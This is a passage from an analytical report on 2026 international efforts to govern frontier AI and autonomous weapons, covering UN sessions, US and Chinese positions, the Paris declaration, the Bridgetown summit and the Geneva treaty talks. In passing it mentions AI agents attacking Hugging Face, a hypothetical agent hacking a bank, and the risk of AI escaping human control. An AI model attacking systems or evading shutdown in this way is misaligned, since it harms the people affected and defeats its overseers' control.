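The leaders come from across the political spectrum, with the centre-right slightly the largest group. Support for international oversight of AI outside the United States is therefore not confined to the left. This range is less surprising than Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders appearing at the same event, because governments of different parties often sign joint statements. It also doesn't show that opposition parties in these countries agree, and a new government could withdraw its country's support.

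The most important gap is the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which Stanciuc noted. The signatories' countries have few leading AI companies, although the Netherlands has ASML and the Emirates are building large data centres. Other leaders could still sign, but the Finnish version lists only the original names.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' efforts at the UN but wanted "practical solutions". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists demands that include licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself. Aguirre also wants countries to shut out of their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Each country could adopt these measures alone, which makes them faster than the leaders' third request but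 does not solve the problem of rivals abroad.

### AI at the General Assembly and the Security Council

The leaders published their call just before the annual speeches at the UN General Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day of the call, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had already named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

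In his farewell address on 22 September, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Two months later he explained that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This is a weaker demand than a pause, because companies could keep developing AI as long as safety measures kept up. Companies have a financial interest in saying that the measures are keeping up, so responsible pacing would need independent evaluators, and possibly the institution that Stubb and Støre proposed.

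The next day France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened a briefing on the risks of frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to acquire knowledge that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

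Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Aguirre summarises their requests as international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei warned that the risks now required governments to act and that companies could not simply regulate themselves. According to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the Vatican appeal, described AI beyond human control as a danger that no country could contain alone.

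Common testing standards could also help OpenAI and Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, as Yandle's theory predicts. Delangue's company had been the victim of OpenAI's agents, but it depends on developers being free to share models, which strict licensing might prevent. Because all three asked for common standards despite their different interests, the request is harder to dismiss as a plan by the largest companies to protect themselves.

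The briefing did not produce a binding decision. If the Council ever votes on one, the United States and China can each veto it.

### Why the United States refuses

In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position with that of China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump had called the alarm about AI a hoax the week before, and if he believed that, he had little reason to accept international rules.

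His officials have given other reasons. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" to American partners in Washington. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth. He also proposed "innovation sovereignty", the idea that a country's independence depends on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and that free-market economies should work on these together.

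Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had made a similar argument about sovereignty at the UN a year earlier. He objects to international authority, not to dialogue, so his position leaves room for agreements in which each country keeps control of its own decisions.

Within days, the administration agreed with China to set up the channel for AI incidents. The two governments also planned a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". This agreement on vocabulary did not commit either country to limiting or banning superintelligence.

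The channel is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax, because governments do not need a special line for incidents that cannot happen. Trump's tone had also changed a little by November, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

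Helberg's argument about growth applies to any strict rules, including American ones. It is a weak argument against the leaders' second request because sharing incident reports would hardly slow growth. The argument about sovereignty applies more specifically to international institutions and matters most for the third request. An inspectorate with a right to enter American laboratories would clearly limit American independence, while a body that only compared test results would not.

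### What China supports

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, set out his government's position at the same Security Council meeting. *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, summarises his speech. Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early global framework with broad support. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that people must always make the final decision when armies use AI.

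Much of the speech was about access to technology. Fu said that every country had the right to choose its own AI products, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. He did not name the United States, but the criticism was clearly aimed at it, since it restricts sales of advanced chips to China and organises meetings of friendly countries like the one Helberg addressed. Fu also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and invited more states to join the AI organisation that China has founded in Shanghai.

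China seems much closer to the leaders' call than the United States is. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the Washington summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

But Fu's speech, as Xinhua reported it, included no offer to allow inspections of Chinese laboratories or to limit what Chinese companies may build. China gives up little by supporting a global framework while the United States refuses to join one, and it wins sympathy among developing countries. A proposal that included inspectors would be a better test of what China would accept. Perhaps China did not sign the leaders' call because the call mentions verification, though it may simply have preferred not to join an initiative led by European governments.

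Fu spoke to the Council again on 24 November. He said that AI could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse, and asked all states to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, researchers and heads of AI companies, in Paris and online. His three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The French presidency published the resulting text as a call (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)), while the Dutch government called it a declaration (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*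 (2026)).

The leaders of nine countries signed on the day. Five of them, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had also supported the September call, which the Paris text cites. The other four, Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, had not been among its first signatories. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not. Macron said that by 23 November the totals had risen to 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

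The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the results in a standard format unless they are sensitive, and to share information about serious incidents. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

The developers' most useful promise was to build in ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". The Hugging Face attack happened in this period, which the September call mostly did not cover. The promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with developers' existing practices. A company could therefore argue that it was already doing enough.

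Almost nothing remains of the international institution in the Paris text, which says only that the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Including nine companies in the negotiations may have made it harder to agree on an inspectorate, but several of the governments may not have wanted one either.

The declaration is not legally binding. It has no deadline, no secretariat and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but those standards are legally binding only where national law makes them so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Red Lines campaign, said the text lacked means of enforcement.

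Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a country, which is similar to what Aguirre had demanded in September. This requirement could work without a treaty or American consent, because few AI companies would want to lose all their European customers. It would be less effective for models that a company uses only internally, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs.

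After the Paris meeting, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 next, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The summit in Bridgetown

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. They wanted to narrow the gap between the growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, universities, AI safety organisations and civil society (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

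Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, spoke for countries that buy AI but do not build it. She thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small country could write that into its own contracts, but it would have much more influence over a large company if many countries insisted on the same terms.

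The summit produced two separate requests. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Most governments had wanted similar things from the UN's AI meeting in July. Capacity also matters for safety, because a country that cannot test a model in its own languages may not notice when the model is unsafe. The UN's scientific panel had pointed out the day before that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

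The other request concerned frontier AI more directly. Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Mottley added that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

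Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Ranne belongs to the Finns Party, a nationalist party that is generally suspicious of international institutions, so her support is better evidence of a broad coalition than another centrist prime minister's would be.

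Neither request binds a state or opens treaty negotiations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. The United States could not stop the General Assembly from starting work on it, because the Assembly votes by majority and no country has a veto. In 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban. The United States and most other nuclear powers voted against the negotiations and then stayed away from them.

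## The attempt to open treaty talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, 128 countries meeting in Geneva agreed to draft an instrument on such weapons by 2028, but they did not agree that it would be a treaty. Of the ten cases, this one came closest to a negotiating mandate. About a hundred governments supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, but the forum works by consensus, so a single country could block negotiations.

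### The campaign since 2013

Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its leading figures included Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons aimed at people and requires human control over the rest.

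The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took a similar position in 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

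In May 2014 the Holy See was one of the first states to call for a ban, along with Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt. It is a full party to the convention under which the Geneva talks take place, so it can do more there than at the UN General Assembly, where it is only an observer. In 2015 its delegation submitted a paper in favour of a prohibition, on the grounds that a machine cannot make the moral judgements that killing requires. Its diplomats have since asked for a binding instrument and for a moratorium while states negotiate one. Pope Francis made the same case to the G7 in 2024, and just over two weeks before the Geneva conference met, Leo XIV urged it to act.

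The Catholic peace movement Pax Christi and the Dutch peace organisation PAX promoted an interfaith declaration against autonomous weapons, which more than 160 religious leaders and organisations signed late in 2014. The signatories' argument was easier to turn into law than the six principles of the Rome Call, because they addressed one kind of decision and asked governments for one thing.

Support among states grew quickly towards the end. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states told a meeting in Geneva in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during a single week of talks in 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them.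 Midway through the November conference, the coalition announced 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That total is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiations, and a government can be open to talks without wanting them.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 a third resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States voted for the first two but joined Russia in opposing the third.

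More states voted for these resolutions than are ready to negotiate, because the resolutions called for less. The 2025 text called on the parties in Geneva to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiation", but did not itself start negotiations.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. The convention is a general framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons or dangers. A new protocol would bind only the states that consented to it, but the parties must first adopt it by consensus.

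In 1995 the parties to the convention banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely, which is an encouraging precedent. They tightened the rules on mines the following year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a report in *The Guardian* that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That is true of restrictions on particular weapons, but the parties added a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

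CCW parties cannot settle disputes by majority vote, even over their agenda, though states can in many other international bodies. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, a religious group that works on disarmament, argues that consensus began as an aspiration and became a requirement, which gives great power to anyone willing to withhold agreement. Løvold (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

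Supporters of a treaty have accepted these rules for years because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties. A protocol they joined would cover most of the countries that develop advanced autonomous weapons. The rule that makes agreement difficult also reassures these countries that others cannot outvote them.

Progress under the consensus rule has been slow. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (CCW (2025)). The group spent three years drafting these elements with that question still open.

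Work on the text finished in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. But the United States and Russia had first removed several safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Supporters accepted the weaker text, probably because they needed an agreed report to support their request for negotiations in November.

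### What the majority proposed

On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. The group included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, but not Britain. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), it proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting.

Bot Mutiny reports that Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Austria, Belgium, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a one-year deadline at the conference. A larger group, a clear majority, backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Either proposal would have been a full negotiating mandate, because each specified a treaty and a date.

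### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The week before the conference, Russia had already stopped two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas. It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner", and it wanted any state to be able to end the observers' session by complaining. The main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. EU members, the United States, Britain and Panama objected.

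The same dispute disrupted the opening of the review conference on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once delegates reached the mandate, they drafted much of it in closed sessions. The table is based on the most detailed account of those sessions, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

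| Time | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Perhaps no negotiation and no treaty |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law | A treaty with few new rules |
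| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption | A treaty becomes one possible outcome |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Real negotiations, but the legal status left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Drafting, with both the content and the legal status left open |

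Until about two o'clock, the supporters were willing to leave the instrument's legal form open but still required that it prohibit or restrict something. In the last hours they gave up that requirement too, so the text could consist entirely of advice on applying existing law.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. That may have been true, or it may have been a tactic to make the other side concede.

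The American role is less clear. The United States opposed a binding mandate and preferred voluntary norms, and Løvold says that it and Russia weakened the text earlier in the week. But he attributes the final objections only to Russia. The United States might have accepted the two o'clock version, or might have objected if Russia had not done so first.

Other reports support the main points of this account. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from Friday evening carried by The Straits Times, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor to object and propose small amendments, and Russian and American delegates gathering around the Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni. It lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried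 by ABC News, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. None of these reports confirms the full hour-by-hour sequence of drafts.

### What the new mandate allows

According to Jurist's account of the conference's draft final document, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties would still have to agree by consensus to adopt a protocol, so Russia or the United States could block it again in 2028.

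*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward". This view has some support, because the 2023 mandate was for a set of elements, while the new one is for the instrument itself, and the reported wording does not rule out a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement" but admitted that the outcome could be seen as falling short, because Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

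ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in both Geneva and Washington, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking. The critics have the stronger argument, because the dispute was over whether Russia and the United States would commit to negotiating legal limits, not whether experts could draft something, and the two countries made no such commitment. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had warned on Friday that leaving without any deal would be terrible for the world. The supporters' fear of that outcome gave Russia much of its bargaining power.

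### Why some states object to new rules

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons, and Britain has argued similarly. Under this law, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not launch an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. These rules apply whatever weapon they use, so an army may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

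Most of the governments at the conference replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. Deciding whether civilian harm is excessive requires someone to judge a particular situation, and the commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will attack or when. If it then kills a family, prosecutors may find it hard to show that anyone intended the deaths or could have foreseen them. A specific rule could require the commander to know enough about the target and the area beforehand. States also banned blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which shows that they sometimes want a specific rule when a general one arguably applies.

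Another objection is that autonomous weapons cannot be regulated until they are defined. The provisional definition in the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Taken literally, that could include the automatic guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1980s, which few people want to ban. It is also unclear how much intervention is enough, since a soldier with two seconds to approve each target is technically involved but may not really be making a decision.

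This objection has been weaker since September 2026, when the parties, including Russia and the United States, accepted a text defining the weapons. Negotiators can also settle the remaining details during the talks, as they did with the definition of an anti-personnel mine in 1997. A broad definition doesn't have to lead to a broad ban, because a treaty could allow automatic defence against missiles and prohibit only weapons that target people.

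The most serious objection to a complete ban is that autonomous weapons might save lives. The United States has argued in Geneva since 2018 that more precise weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it can abort an attack if a sensor detects a child. If such weapons proved more accurate than frightened soldiers, more civilians would die under a complete ban.

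Better accuracy in some situations does not justify unrestricted use in all of them. The Red Cross proposal would still allow many autonomous weapons to be used against military objects, within limits on place and time. No one knows whether accuracy in tests would hold up against smoke, camouflage and an enemy who deliberately imitates civilians. Cheap autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, so total deaths might rise even if each attack became more precise. The Holy See's argument does not depend on accuracy, because it holds that only a person may decide to take a life, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Someone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill will not accept that argument.

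Armies also have a practical reason to want autonomous weapons. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist. A country at war is unlikely to give up autonomous drones unless its enemy does the same, and neither could easily check that the other had, because the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be only software. That difficulty is a better argument for working on verification than for refusing to negotiate, but supporters of a treaty have not solved it.

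### What the landmine treaty achieved without the great powers

The parties to the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines either, and settled for tighter restrictions in May 1996. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to come back and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December.

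Religious groups were an important part of the campaign to ban landmines. The Jesuit Refugee Service worked with survivors in Cambodia, and one of them, Tun Channareth, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Church organisations in many countries lobbied their own governments. The Holy See signed the treaty at the first opportunity and ratified it within three months.

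The United States took part in the Oslo talks and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel also did not join the treaty. Under a consensus rule, the American request would have led to a weaker treaty or none at all.

The treaty still changed a great deal. More than 160 states joined and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in mines almost disappeared. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, partly because the treaty brought attention and money to mine clearance. New wars later pushed casualties up again. The United States did not join and kept a stockpile, but it also largely stopped using anti-personnel mines.

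Russia's absence eventually weakened the treaty among its own members. Russia laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine after 2022, and the United States gave Ukraine, a party to the treaty, anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Finland signed the call for control of frontier AI later in 2026. Governments that generally favour international rules may still abandon one that a hostile neighbour has never accepted.

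### What the nuclear ban changed

States negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly and adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. Religious support was again broad and included the Holy See, the World Council of Churches and the Japanese Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons and no member of NATO has joined.

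The nuclear ban treaty has not led any country to give up a warhead, but its members have promised to help people harmed by nuclear tests, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Supporters hope the stigma the treaty has attached to these weapons will grow, but nuclear governments see their arsenals as essential to their survival and have so far kept them despite the stigma.

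Autonomous weapons are probably somewhere between the two. Like mines, they can be fairly cheap, and many countries could make or buy them, so a treaty among most states would restrict many potential users. Companies in those countries would have to stop supplying prohibited weapons, and armies would have to consider the treaty when fighting alongside American forces. But the leading military powers expect much more from autonomy than they did from mines. It may also be impossible to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person chose its target, whereas a campaigner can photograph a mine in a field. Stigma would then be less effective, because a government could plausibly deny what it did.

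### Plans for talks outside the convention

Calls to negotiate outside the convention began before the vote. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told Norwegian radio that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal restrictions in Geneva. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like the ones that produced the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. After the conference Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to seek a treaty outside the convention.

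These proposals come from campaigners and a humanitarian organisation, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have offered to host negotiations. Austria would be an obvious candidate because it has sponsored the General Assembly resolutions and hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, which more than 140 countries attended. Norway has experience with similar treaties, having hosted the final talks on landmines and begun the process on cluster munitions.

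The General Assembly is the other possible route. Its informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 included countries that are not parties to the CCW. A majority there could open negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016. The 2025 resolution received 156 votes, but it left the work in Geneva, so a proposal to open negotiations in the General Assembly might not win a majority. Some of the larger supporters, such as France and Germany, may hesitate. Both joined the call for a strict mandate in October, but they stayed away from the nuclear ban talks and may see little value in an autonomous weapons treaty that would restrict their armies but not Russia's.

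The new Geneva mandate could make it harder to recruit such governments, since they can say they want to wait for its results in 2028. Løvold told Reuters on the last day that the draft looked designed to keep the talks trapped for years. But the mandate does not prevent a second process, and states have run two at once before. They adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin in 2008 while CCW parties were still discussing the same weapons in Geneva, where the talks failed in 2011. A group of willing states could do the same with autonomous weapons and begin with the definition that Russia and the United States have accepted.
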